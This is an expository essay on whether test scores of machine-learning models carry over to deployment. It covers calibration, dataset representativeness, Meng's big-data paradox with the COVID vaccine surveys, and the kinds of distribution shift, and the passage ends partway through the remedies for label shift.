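# Representativeness, Drift and Bias in Training Data, and the Validity of Deployed Machine-Learning Models

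## From a test score to performance in use

Machine learning builds a computer program from examples instead of rules written by hand. In supervised learning, the most common form, each example pairs *inputs*, the facts available about a case, with a *label*, the outcome someone recorded for it. An algorithm uses these examples, the *training data*, to find a function that turns inputs into labels. This function is the *model*. Lenders use models to estimate who will default, courts to estimate which defendants will miss their trial, and child welfare agencies to decide which reports of neglect to investigate. An organisation usually deploys a model because it scored well on examples held back from training. Most of the people it will be used on are not in those examples, so the score supports deployment only if some further assumptions about the data hold.

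*An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built to predict which thyroid-cancer patients would develop disease that radioactive iodine, a common treatment after surgery, no longer controls. The inputs were twelve facts available before the first dose, including age, tumour size and two gene mutations. The label was whether doctors later diagnosed the disease as refractory, meaning resistant to the iodine. The researchers randomly selected 212 of 302 patients at a hospital in Nanjing as training data and set the other 90 aside as a *test set*. Their chosen model, a random forest, combines the output of a thousand decision trees into a probability for each patient.

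### What a held-out test measures

Scoring a model requires a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong a single prediction is. It may be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, or the squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened. Most training methods adjust the model until its average loss on the training data is small, so this average is a poor guide to how the model will do on new cases. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, using the records of 20,207 trauma patients. They trained models on random subsets of the records to predict death in hospital, then scored each model on its own training data, using a scale on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models trained on small subsets scored from 0.7 to just under 1, while a model trained on all the records scored 0.815.

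Held-out data remove this flattery. For a model $f$ and $n$ test cases with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the test score is the average loss

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big).$$

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes this *empirical error* as an estimate of the *expected error* $R_P$, the average loss over every case that the source of the data could produce. Here $P$, the training distribution, gives the probabilities with which inputs and labels occur in that source. The estimate is sound if the test cases played no part in building the model, are independent draws from $P$, and are numerous enough, though weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice. Larger test sets make the estimate more precise. A classifier that gets 90% of its test cases right has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points on 10,000 cases, but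 about 3 points on 90. The American defence research agency DARPA adopted this kind of test in the late 1980s, after years of grand promises from the researchers it funded, and it has since become the field's ordinary standard of proof.

A random split draws the training and test sets from the same distribution, $P$. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) concludes that such a test cannot show whether a model predicts well outside the population the data came from. Collins and colleagues object to calling the two sets "independent", since both come from the same source. They prefer methods that resample the whole dataset, which waste less data but still estimate performance only for the population behind it. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that if the data contain some quirk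 of how people collected them, a random split puts the quirk in both sets, and a model that exploits it passes the test.

Repeating a random split does not show how a model will perform on later data. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) used readings taken once a second aboard a Canadian Coast Guard ship. Each model's error was almost the same across ten random splits, but the ranking of the two families of models reversed when the researchers trained on earlier readings and tested on later ones. Under a random split, the training data included readings from moments before or after nearly every test reading, so the models only had to fill small gaps.

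Whether to split data randomly or by date depends on the data the model will be used on. *Beyond IID* (2026) describes two hypothetical analysts working on financial transactions. One has to classify transactions from the same historical pool as her training data, so a random split is right and a split by date would understate performance. The other has to predict future transactions, so a random split would overstate performance.

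A new test set can differ from the original even when researchers carefully repeat the way it was collected. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss an experiment in which Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, a test collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. One possible explanation was that researchers had reused the old test set for years and might have tuned their models to it. But the newer, more accurate models lost less than the older ones, which is evidence against that explanation. Recht's group attributed the drop to small differences in how they had gathered the images. The models kept the same order from best to worst, so the original scores are good enough for choosing between models but of little use for knowing the error rate on new pictures.

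### The argument and its premises

Call the distribution of inputs and outcomes that a model meets in use $Q$, the deployment distribution, and the people, cases or settings behind it the *target population*. Someone who deploys a model on the strength of its test score is then relying on an argument with three premises:

1. The data represent the target population.
2. The patterns in the data persist when the model is in use.
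3. The label measures what matters.

If the score is a sound estimate for $P$ and all three premises hold, performance in use should be close to the score. A little algebra shows where it can go wrong. Let $R_Q$ be the average loss in use, judged against the outcome as people record it, and $R^{*}_Q$ the average loss in use judged against the outcome that actually matters. Then

$$R^{*}_Q-\hat R=(R_P-\hat R)+(R_Q-R_P)+(R^{*}_Q-R_Q).$$

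The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks with more test cases. The second is the effect of *distribution shift*, any difference between $P$ and $Q$. It covers the first two premises, and researchers divide it into covariate, label and concept shift according to what has changed. The last bracket is the effect of using a label that is a poor proxy for the real outcome, and it includes label bias. A larger test set from the same source does not reduce either of the last two. The last is harder to measure because $R^{*}_Q$ depends on an outcome that may not be recorded anywhere.

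Freiesleben and Zezulka take this form of reasoning from educational testing, where a score supports a conclusion only together with stated assumptions. They borrow the image of a bridge with several spans, any one of which can bring down the inference even if the others hold. A false premise removes the user's reason for expecting the score to hold, but it does not prove that the model performs badly. The bracketed terms can be negative or cancel each other, and a model may happen to meet easier cases in use than in testing.

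The premises can hold to varying degrees. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) note in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* that nearly every prediction task violates these premises slightly, since the training data come from the past and the predictions concern the future. They consider it more useful to ask how large the mismatch is.

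The remedy also depends on which premise fails. The essay *External Validity* argues that collecting new data and retraining, the usual advice for a failing model, works in only a minority of cases. It helps when the original sample was slightly unrepresentative, but not when the label was a poor proxy from the start, because the new data will carry the same label.

The machine-learning literature has borrowed its terms for these concerns from the social sciences. *Validity* is the degree to which the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a model's output in its intended use. *Internal validity* is the degree to which a finding holds within the setting studied, and *external validity* is the degree to which it extends to other people, places and times. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it claims to capture. Premises 1 and 2 concern external validity,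 and premise 3 concerns construct validity. Internal validity concerns the starting point of the argument, which is whether the score is sound for the data at hand. *Measure*, guidance from the American standards agency NIST, asks developers to document all three. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) remarks that external validity is the most familiar of the criteria it lists and urges the field to take up the others.

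In an example from Coston and colleagues, courts want to know which defendants will commit a crime if released, but developers train the model on re-arrests because nobody observes all crime. The model may predict re-arrest accurately, even in new places and later years, and still predict crime inaccurately, because the police are more likely to arrest some offenders than others.

### Ranking and probability

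So far "performance" has meant one number. For models that output probabilities at least two properties matter, and they can come apart.

*Discrimination* is how well a model ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly picked case with the outcome gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly picked case without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than random ranking, and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the outcome.

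Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, show the difference between a test score and performance in use with a model for ovarian tumours. Dividing every probability the model produces by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the patients are still ranked in the same order. But a woman who almost certainly has cancer would then appear to need no major surgery.

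Two numbers summarise calibration. The *intercept* concerns the general level of the predictions: 0 is ideal, a positive value means that the model underestimates risk on average, and a negative one that it overestimates. The *slope* $b$ concerns their spread. It comes from fitting

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\,\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted probability and $p$ the actual one. (For the intercept, analysts fix $b$ at 1 and estimate $a$ alone.) A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk.

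Tan and colleagues tested their thyroid-cancer model again, unaltered, on 122 patients from another hospital. Testing a finished model on data from a different place or organisation is called *external validation*. They also kept the cut-off they had set on the training data, above which the model flags a patient as high-risk.

| | Test set, first hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients (refractory) | 90 (14) | 122 (18) |
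| AUROC | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| Average predicted risk | 7.3% | 24.1% |
| Observed frequency | 15.6% | 14.8% |
| Calibration intercept | 0.843 | −0.841 |
| Calibration slope | 0.366 | 0.304 |
| Patients flagged (refractory) | 11 (9) | 35 (14) |

The AUROC hardly changed between the two hospitals, but the predicted probabilities went from about half the true rate at the first to well above it at the second. The flags also became less reliable. Nine of the 11 patients flagged at the first hospital turned out to have refractory disease, compared with only 14 of 35 at the second. A doctor who looked only at the AUROC would not have seen either change.

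Tan and colleagues write that calibration deteriorated markedly at the second hospital. That is fair for the level of the predictions, since the error changed direction. But the calibration slope, which was very poor at the second hospital (0.304), was already 0.366 on the first hospital's own test set. With a slope of 0.304, where the model gives one patient fifty times the odds of another, the observed odds differ on average by a factor of little more than three. Most of this exaggeration was therefore present before the model was used at the second hospital. The most likely reason is the small training set, which had only 32 refractory patients. The second hospital's sample was also small, with 18 refractory patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC there runs from 0.829 to 0.955. The study is good evidence that a model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated,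 but weak evidence on how large that discrepancy usually is.

The external validation also doesn't show which premise failed. A mutation in the TERT gene, one of the model's strongest predictors, occurred in 7.5% of the training patients and 23.8% of those at the second hospital, which points to premise 1. Tan and colleagues also suspect differences in laboratory tests and in how pathologists read tissue samples, which could alter the relation between inputs and outcome (premise 2). Median follow-up was 16 months at the second hospital, compared with at least 33 at the first, so some patients at the second whose disease would later become refractory may have been recorded as free of refractory disease (premise 3).

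Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. With data from enough local patients, analysts can re-estimate $a$ and $b$ and correct every predicted probability. Tan and colleagues want this done before any doctor relies on the probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues note that the correction keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk, so it cannot improve discrimination.

Some other well-known faults can be mistaken for a failed premise, but they have different causes. *Overfitting* occurs when a model fits accidents of its particular training examples, and a test on properly held-out data from the same population will reveal it. *Data leakage* occurs when training uses information that will not exist when the model makes a prediction, such as a scan taken after treatment, so the score is too high even for $P$. *Data poisoning* is an attacker's tampering with the training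 data, which NIST treats as a security problem.

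## What makes a dataset representative

The first premise is that the data represent the target population. Checking this requires deciding what "represent" means. In 1979 and 1980 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on how scientists and other writers used the phrase "representative sample", and found several meanings. A dataset can be representative in one of these senses and badly unrepresentative in another. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) applied Kruskal and Mosteller's list of meanings to recent machine-learning datasets.

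### Five meanings and one survey

From April 2020 the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University ran a daily COVID-19 survey with Facebook. Facebook invited a random sample of its active users, and about 250,000 people in the United States answered each week. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the 181,949 people who answered in one wave of March 2021 with the adult population.

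In the weakest of the five meanings, *unsupported assertion*, someone calls the data representative without giving a reason. The Facebook survey was the largest public health survey ever conducted in the United States, but its size doesn't show whether the people who answered were representative. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found unsupported assertions in 10 of the 108 papers that introduced datasets in a special track of the 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper described its questions, taken from Wikipedia, as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information".

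*Absence of selective forces* means that nothing about a person affects the chance of being in the sample. Drawing names at random achieves this if everyone drawn answers. The Facebook survey met neither condition, because Facebook could invite only its own users, and those invited chose whether to answer.

A dataset is a *miniature* if it has the same proportions as the population. The Facebook survey's respondents were not a miniature of American adults, since only 19% had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of the population. Survey researchers often correct such mismatches by *weighting*, or counting some answers more than others. But the Facebook survey's weights did not account for education, and they raised the 19% only to 21%.

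A *typical case* is close to the average or most common member of a group. White people were the largest racial group among the respondents, as in the population. But the respondents' largest educational group was people with some college but no four-year degree, while among all adults it was people who had never been to college.

*Coverage* means that the sample contains enough of every kind of person, regardless of their proportions. The survey did much better on this measure. Black adults made up 6% of respondents and 12% of the population, so the sample was a poor miniature of the population, but 6% of 181,949 is nearly 11,000 people, which is plenty for a separate analysis. However, the survey did not cover any adults who did not use Facebook.

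Kruskal and Mosteller also noted a sixth use, which they recommended, in which "representative sample" is a placeholder for a sampling method that the writer goes on to describe. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard want writers to state the purpose and target population as well, because readers cannot tell from a description of the method what the data were supposed to be good for.

### Representative of whom, and for what

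*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) describes representativeness as the ability of one thing to stand for another, and argues that it holds only in a given context and for chosen characteristics. The same answers to the Facebook survey might stand for Facebook's users quite well and for American adults badly.

The hope that a sample can represent its population in every respect is as old as sampling. When the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær proposed sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, some of his colleagues thought it dangerous to replace observation with calculation. Kiær compared a sample to a small barrel containing the same mixture as a large one, so that anything learned from the small barrel would also hold for the large one. Chasalow and Levy call this kind of match *universal representativeness* and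 consider it impossible, because the sample would have to match the population on every variable and every combination of variables.

Each added characteristic multiplies the number of groups to match, so the groups can soon outnumber the people in the sample. In an experiment with census data, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard matched a sample of 31,306 people on three age bands, two sexes and nine racial categories, which makes 54 groups. Ten more yes-or-no characteristics would have made 55,296. Someone therefore has to choose which characteristics to match, and a sensible choice depends on what the data are for.

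Early samplers often matched a few known characteristics of the population and assumed that the rest would match too. This works when the characteristics are strongly correlated, as with arm length, where people with average left arms will have roughly average right arms. Most things that surveys measure are much less closely related, and matching had problems in practice. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman addressed this problem by treating representativeness as a property of the sampling method instead of the sample. A single random sample can be unrepresentative, but the errors of random sampling average out over many draws, and their likely size can be calculated, even for variables nobody thought to match. The chances of selection can also be unequal as long as they are known, so researchers can sample a small group heavily and then weight its answers down to its share of the population.

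### Matching proportions or covering variety

The two meanings that matter most for machine learning, miniature and coverage, conflict when the budget is fixed. Native Americans are 0.9% of the California workers in the census data, so a miniature of 1,000 people would include nine of them, too few to learn much about. Including 100 would improve coverage but leave fewer places for everyone else and distort the proportions. Of the NeurIPS papers, 61% used the coverage meaning and 14% used the miniature meaning.

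Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested the drawbacks of each choice. They used data on 195,665 working people in California from a 2018 census survey and fitted linear regressions to predict the logarithm of a person's income from nine facts, including age, schooling, hours worked and race. In each of five rounds, they held back a fifth of the people for testing, then trained one model on everyone else and others on samples a fifth as large. They made the miniature by drawing people at random within the 54 groups, and used two methods for coverage. *Density sampling* gives people a higher chance of selection if few others resemble them, and a *determinantal point process* (DPP) favours sets of people who differ from one another.

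| Training data | Mean squared error | Difference in predicted incomes | Racial diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training data | 0.791 | 0.229 | |
| Miniature | 0.792 | 0.240 | 1.18 |
| Coverage, density sampling | 0.832 | 0.164 | 1.82 |
| Coverage, DPP | 0.799 | 0.214 | 1.94 |

The third column measures the difference between the distributions of predicted income for White and Native American workers, where 0 means no difference. The last column is the entropy of the racial mix, which is 0 if everyone belongs to the same category and about 2.2 if all nine categories are equally common.

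The miniature, with a fifth of the people, did almost exactly as well as the full data. Density sampling raised the error by 5% and the DPP raised it by 1%, but both reduced the difference between the two groups' predicted incomes. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard treat this as a gain in fairness and speak of more equal accuracy, but the figures do not establish that. The difference in predictions does not measure error, and a model can reduce it by becoming less accurate for one group. Other evidence addresses whether under-represented groups suffer higher errors.

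The ranking reversed outside California. When Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard applied the California models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the density sample gave better predictions than the miniature in 41 of the 50 places, by 4% on average. Models trained on Massachusetts data showed the same pattern.

The likely reason is that a straight line fits incomes only roughly. With more than 31,000 people and so few inputs, chance differences between samples should hardly matter, so all the samples would give nearly the same line if the linear model were correct. Because the model is only approximate, the line fits best where the training data are densest. A line trained on the miniature therefore fits the most common kinds of Californian best, while density sampling spreads the good fit over kinds of people who may be more common elsewhere. The trade-off might be milder with a more flexible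 model. The experiment used one type of data and simple models, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

The right choice depends on how much is known about the target population. A miniature is suitable when the model will be used on the population its data came from and its owners will judge it by average error. Coverage is better when the model will be used on a different population, or when it must work for each group separately. Tan and colleagues' thyroid-cancer model was used at a hospital where the TERT mutation was much more common, so it might have performed better if its training sample had included more carriers.

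Coverage methods also need checking against the groups they are supposed to help. Density sampling favours people with unusual combinations of characteristics, but members of a marginalised group may not have unusual combinations. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an experiment in which an algorithm chose varied sets of photographs but did not necessarily improve the balance of men and women, because pictures of men and women could be very similar by the algorithm's measure.

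### Why size does not cure selection

Even a large dataset can be unrepresentative. An agency asked Meng whether a 5% survey sample is more trustworthy than an administrative dataset that covers 80% of the population. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) answers with a formula for the error of an average.

Take a population of $N$ people, each with a value $Y$, such as 1 for vaccinated and 0 for unvaccinated. The dataset records $n$ of them. Then

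$$\bar Y_{\text{recorded}}-\bar Y_{\text{population}}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma.$$

Here $f=n/N$ is the fraction of the population in the dataset (earlier, $f$ was a model). The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how much $Y$ varies across the population. If everyone had the same value, a single response would be enough. Meng calls $\rho$ the *data defect correlation*. Let $r$ be 1 for each person in the dataset and 0 for everyone else. Then $\rho$ is the correlation between $r$ and $Y$ over the whole population. It is positive if people with high values of $Y$ are more likely to be in the dataset.

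The derivation starts from the recorded average, which is the population average of $rY$ divided by $f$, the population average of $r$. Subtracting the true average leaves the covariance of $r$ and $Y$, divided by $f$. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $r$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so dividing by $f$ gives the formula. It is exact for any dataset whose recorded values are correct, however the data came about.

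Suppose there are 250 million adults, half of them vaccinated, so that $\sigma=0.5$. A survey collects 250,000 responses, which makes $f=0.001$, and $\rho$ is 0.005. The error is

$$0.005\times\sqrt{\frac{0.999}{0.001}}\times 0.5\approx 0.079,$$

or 7.9 percentage points. For a random sample of this size the standard error would be 0.1 points. To find what the survey is worth, Meng asks how large a random sample would have the same expected squared error. This *effective sample size* is approximately

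$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}\approx 40.$$

Almost nobody is in the survey, so even a large difference in response rates between groups produces a tiny correlation. In this example, a correlation of 0.005 reduces the effective sample size by 99.98%. About 1.16 in every thousand vaccinated people respond, compared with 0.84 in every thousand unvaccinated people. This makes vaccinated people about 38% more likely to respond, which is plausible.

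If the survey invited ten times as many people and the two groups responded at the same rates as before, the estimate would still be 57.9% and the error 7.9 points, because the mix of respondents would not change. Only the margin of error would shrink, to about a third of its previous size. Meng calls this effect, in which more data make the analyst more confident in a wrong answer, the *big data paradox*.

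Random sampling avoids this problem because it keeps $\rho$ at around $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.00006 for this population. Without random sampling, the error is $\rho\sqrt{N-1}$ times the standard error of a random sample of the same size, or 79 times in this case. For a given $\rho$, this ratio grows with the size of the population, however large the sample. The error falls to zero when the dataset includes everyone, but getting close to zero takes a very large $f$. If $\rho$ is 0.05, data on half of all eligible American voters, some 115 million people, give an estimate no more accurate than one from 400 random responses. The answer to the agency's question therefore depends on $\rho$, which cannot be calculated from the dataset alone because everyone in it has $r=1$, and a correlation can only be calculated if both variables vary.

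### The vaccine surveys

Statisticians had a rare chance to calculate $\rho$ for surveys of vaccination because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of people who had received a first dose. Bradley and colleagues compared these counts with three surveys. The Facebook survey had about 250,000 responses a week, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 per wave, and a panel run by the polling company Ipsos for the news site Axios had about 1,000.

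By mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the vaccination rate by 17 percentage points, the Household Pulse by 14 and the small panel by 4.2. The panel's 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Household Pulse's intervals excluded it in almost every wave, and the Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph. In April, the Facebook survey's estimate was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

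The shortage of less-educated respondents, who were less likely to be vaccinated, explains part of the overestimate. It cannot explain all of it, because the Household Pulse weighted its answers by education and race and was still more than ten points too high in late May. Recruitment seems to have mattered at least as much. Ipsos drew its panel from postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Ipsos panel by age and gender alone, roughly as the Facebook survey did, its estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey.

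A small sample does not make a survey accurate. Of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked, two missed the official figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with a benchmark for people aged 18 to 59 and found statistically significant errors in 29 of them, 24 of which overestimated the share of people vaccinated. The median error was 9.8 percentage points.

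The Facebook survey's designers accepted that it overestimated vaccination, but in *Big data, big problems* (2021), Reinhart and Tibshirani object that $\rho$, when calculated from the total error, includes much more than selection. Respondents may misread a question or lie. The Facebook survey asked whether people had been vaccinated, while the Ipsos panel asked whether they knew anyone who had, with "I have" as one of the possible answers. The Ipsos wording may have made it easier to admit to being unvaccinated. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine an interviewer so intimidating that everybody in a perfectly random sample claims to be vaccinated. The calculated $\rho$ would be large even though there was no selection. Bradley and colleagues concede the point about $\rho$ but maintain that the effective sample size is still a valid measure of total error. It therefore remains unclear how much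 of the well-established overestimate was due to who answered.

Another objection is that $\rho$ can rise while people's willingness to respond stays the same. Reinhart and Tibshirani describe a population of two equal groups, where the second is half as likely as the first to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to respond. If 20% of the first group is vaccinated, the true rate is 15% and the survey estimate is 18%. If 80% is vaccinated, the true rate is 60% and the survey estimate is 72%. The error grows from 3 points to 12 even though each group is as likely to respond as before, so a rising $\rho$ is poor evidence that data quality is getting worse.

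They also point out that the survey was meant to detect local changes quickly. On a day when its ranking of the states by vaccination rate was close to its least accurate, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to match it. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) supports this defence with figures for the same survey. Its median effective sample size was 15 responses for the level of vaccination, but about 10,000 for the change from one week to the next. In India the figures were 2 and about 1,900, out of some 25,000 responses a week.

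Bradley and colleagues had argued that the survey also got the trend wrong. The two findings are compatible because the typical error in a week's change was only 0.7 points, but errors of that size in the same direction add up to about ten points over the fourteen weeks that Yang's team studied. The survey was useful for noticing that vaccination had sped up, but misleading about how much vaccination had risen since February.

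### A poll matched to the population

The organisers of the Facebook survey made little attempt to make their sample a miniature of the population. Those of the Cooperative Election Study, an American academic survey of 60,000 adults, try much harder. They draw a list of people from census data and, for each one, select the most similar person from a pool of volunteers kept by the polling company YouGov. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) used Meng's formula to test how well this worked for the 2024 presidential election.

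The matched sample still had too few Trump voters. After an adjustment for turnout, $\rho$ averaged −0.0030 across the states, compared with −0.0045 in Meng's analysis of the same survey in 2016. Without the adjustment it was −0.0044, and Trump's share was off by 13 points in a typical state and Harris's by 5. Chooi estimates that the 2,503 responses from Pennsylvania had an effective sample size of 18.

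These figures make the survey look worse than it was. They leave out the weights its organisers apply afterwards, which largely remove the error, although those weights use the election result itself. The 13.2% of respondents who chose another candidate, were unsure or did not intend to vote also lower Trump's share of the answers compared with his share of the votes. Chooi counted everyone who was unsure as a Trump voter and still found that the survey understated Trump's support, so the bias is real, but the effective sizes are rough. These sizes all follow from a single national value of $\rho^2$ and differ between states only because the survey reached different fractions of the voters, so they can't show that it did worse in some states than in others.

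Still, matching on these characteristics did not make the sample representative in how it voted. Trump voters were apparently less likely to be in the pool or to respond than other people with the same measurable characteristics. Chooi found that correcting the 2024 figures with the average $\rho$ from 2016 would have cut the typical error from 13 points to 5. The correction would have worked because the bias was similar in both elections, which nobody could have known beforehand.

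### From averages to predictions

Meng's formula is about averages, and machine learning relies on an important one, the test score. The formula applies directly to the test score if the test cases belong to the target population, with the loss on each case replacing $Y$.

Imagine a finished model that would get 10% of a million cases wrong, so that $\sigma=0.3$. The test set contains 10,000 of those cases. Perhaps a hospital discarded patients with incomplete records, and the model does worse on such patients. If the correlation between being in the test set and being a case the model gets wrong is −0.01, the error in the score is

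$$-0.01\times\sqrt{99}\times 0.3\approx -0.03.$$

If a model gets 10% of cases wrong in the target population but only 7% wrong in a test of 10,000 cases, the test is off by 3 points. The usual standard error for a test of that size is 0.3 points, a tenth of the actual mistake. The standard error formula assumes that the labels are correct and that the test cases come from the target population, not from elsewhere, such as a different hospital.

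Meng analysed averages, left individual predictions to a later paper, and described the extension to other quantities as an open problem. Training a predictor differs from estimating an average because a predictor estimates how the outcome depends on the inputs, and a lopsided sample can leave that relation intact. For example, suppose a model predicts vaccination from education and the training data contain too many graduates. The overall vaccination rate in the data is too high, but the rates among graduates and among everyone else may both be right, in which case the model predicts well for both groups. If vaccinated people are more likely to respond whatever their education, however, both rates are too high and so are the model's predictions.

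The usual corrections for non-random samples depend on the same distinction. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) describes two strategies. One estimates each person's chance of being in the data and gives more weight to people who were unlikely to be included. The other predicts the outcome from known characteristics and averages the predictions over the whole population. In their basic form, both require the known characteristics to account for the link between selection and outcome. The Household Pulse's error after weighting suggests that the known characteristics may not account for that link.

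A dataset that is only as informative as 40 random responses for estimating an average may be more useful for training than 40 random examples. In the census experiment, density sampling changed the racial mix drastically but raised the model's error in California by only 5%. Effective sample size is most useful for judging the data used to measure performance, where a small random sample can be better than a large convenience sample. For the model with a 10% error rate, an estimate from 400 correctly labelled cases drawn at random from the target population would have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, half the error of the estimate from 10,000 selected cases.

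## Kinds of difference between training data and use

An unrepresentative sample harms a predictor more when it distorts the relation between inputs and outcome, so researchers classify distribution shifts by what has changed and what has stayed the same.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write $X$ for a case's inputs and $Y$ for its outcome. Their joint distribution factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y).$$

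$P(Y\mid X)$ is the probability of each outcome for cases with given inputs, and $P(X\mid Y)$ is the probability of each set of inputs among cases with a given outcome. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on models that track what students have learned, defines three kinds of shift by the factor that changes.

In *covariate shift*, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. Suppose an employment survey recruits near a college campus and gets too many people under 25. The 45-year-olds in the survey are as likely to have a job as other 45-year-olds, but there are few of them.

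In *label shift*, $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. More of a clinic's patients have flu in winter than in summer, but flu causes the same symptoms all year.

In *concept shift*, $P(Y\mid X)$ changes. Someone with a given job, education and working week tends to earn less in Puerto Rico than in California, so a model trained on Californians will overestimate Puerto Rican incomes.

Some definitions of concept shift also require $P(X)$ to stay the same, but real shifts rarely meet that condition. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) remark in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* that almost every real shift is an unknown mixture of all three kinds. Drift is any of these shifts happening over time.

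The flu example fits the definitions of both label shift and concept shift. Suppose 80% of patients with flu have a cough, compared with 10% of other patients. In summer, 5% of all patients and 30% of those with a cough have flu. In winter, the figures are 20% and 67%. The symptoms of flu are the same in both seasons, so this is label shift. But the probability of flu given a cough more than doubles, so $P(Y\mid X)$ changes too. Bayes' rule implies that label shift always changes $P(Y\mid X)$ unless the inputs completely determine the outcome. Label shift is therefore usually a special case of concept shift, but it is much easier to correct than concept shift in general.

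The size of a loss doesn't show which shift caused it. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, give an example in which a model predicts $Y$ as $\phi X$, where $\phi$ is a fixed number. The example is label shift if the outcome causes the input and the average outcome moves from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$, and covariate shift if the input causes the outcome and the average input moves from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$. The average squared error changes by $(1-\phi)^2(\mu_2^2-\mu_1^2)$ in both cases. Labelled data from both settings would distinguish the two shifts in this example, because the average outcome for a given input changes only under label shift. Zhang and colleagues argue that, in general, analysts need to know how the data came about before they can correctly identify what caused a loss.

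### A remedy for each shift

Under covariate shift, the training data contain the right relation between inputs and outcome but the wrong proportions of cases. *Importance weighting* corrects the proportions. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the frequencies of inputs $x$ in training and in use, the average loss in use is

$$R_Q=\mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{q(X)}{p(X)}\,\ell\big(f(X),Y\big)\right].$$

This is an average over the training distribution in which each case counts $q(x)/p(x)$ times. The $p(x)$ cancels, which leaves the average loss for each input weighted by how common that input is in use. Covariate shift does not change the average loss for a given input, so the result equals the model's average loss in use. Developers can also use these weights to retrain the model, and can calculate them without labels from the deployment.

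A hypothetical model has one input, whether a person is young or old. In the training data, 90% of people are young and 10% are old, and the model's error rate is 5% for young people and 20% for old people, or 6.5% overall. In use, half of the people are old. The error rate stays at 5% for young people but rises to 30% for old people, so the overall rate is 17.5%. Importance weighting counts each young person in the training data 0.56 times and each old person 5 times, which gives an estimated error rate of 12.5%. This estimate accounts for the new age mix but not for the higher error rate among old people, which is due to concept shift.

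*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes the same limit for companies that use language models in place of consumer surveys. Reweighting corrects the forecast if the simulated panel has too many young urban shoppers, but it doesn't remove the error if the language model also exaggerates how keen those shoppers are to buy.

Importance weighting also becomes unreliable where the training data are sparse. With 1,000 test cases, 100 of them old, the weighted estimate in the example has a standard error of 2 percentage points. With only 10 old people, each would count 50 times and the standard error would be 6.3 points. With none, $p(x)$ is 0 for old people and the formula is undefined. The rescaled weighted average would be the 5% error of the young. Chen (2021) adds in *MANDOLINE* that the method works poorly when there are many inputs. Most combinations of many inputs are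 rare, so large weights are hard to avoid.

For label shift, the remedy is to adjust each predicted probability for the new frequency of the outcome:

$$\frac{Q(Y=1\mid x)}{Q(Y=0\mid x)}=\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)}\times\frac{Q(Y=1)/Q(Y=0)}{P(Y=1)/P(Y=0)}.$$

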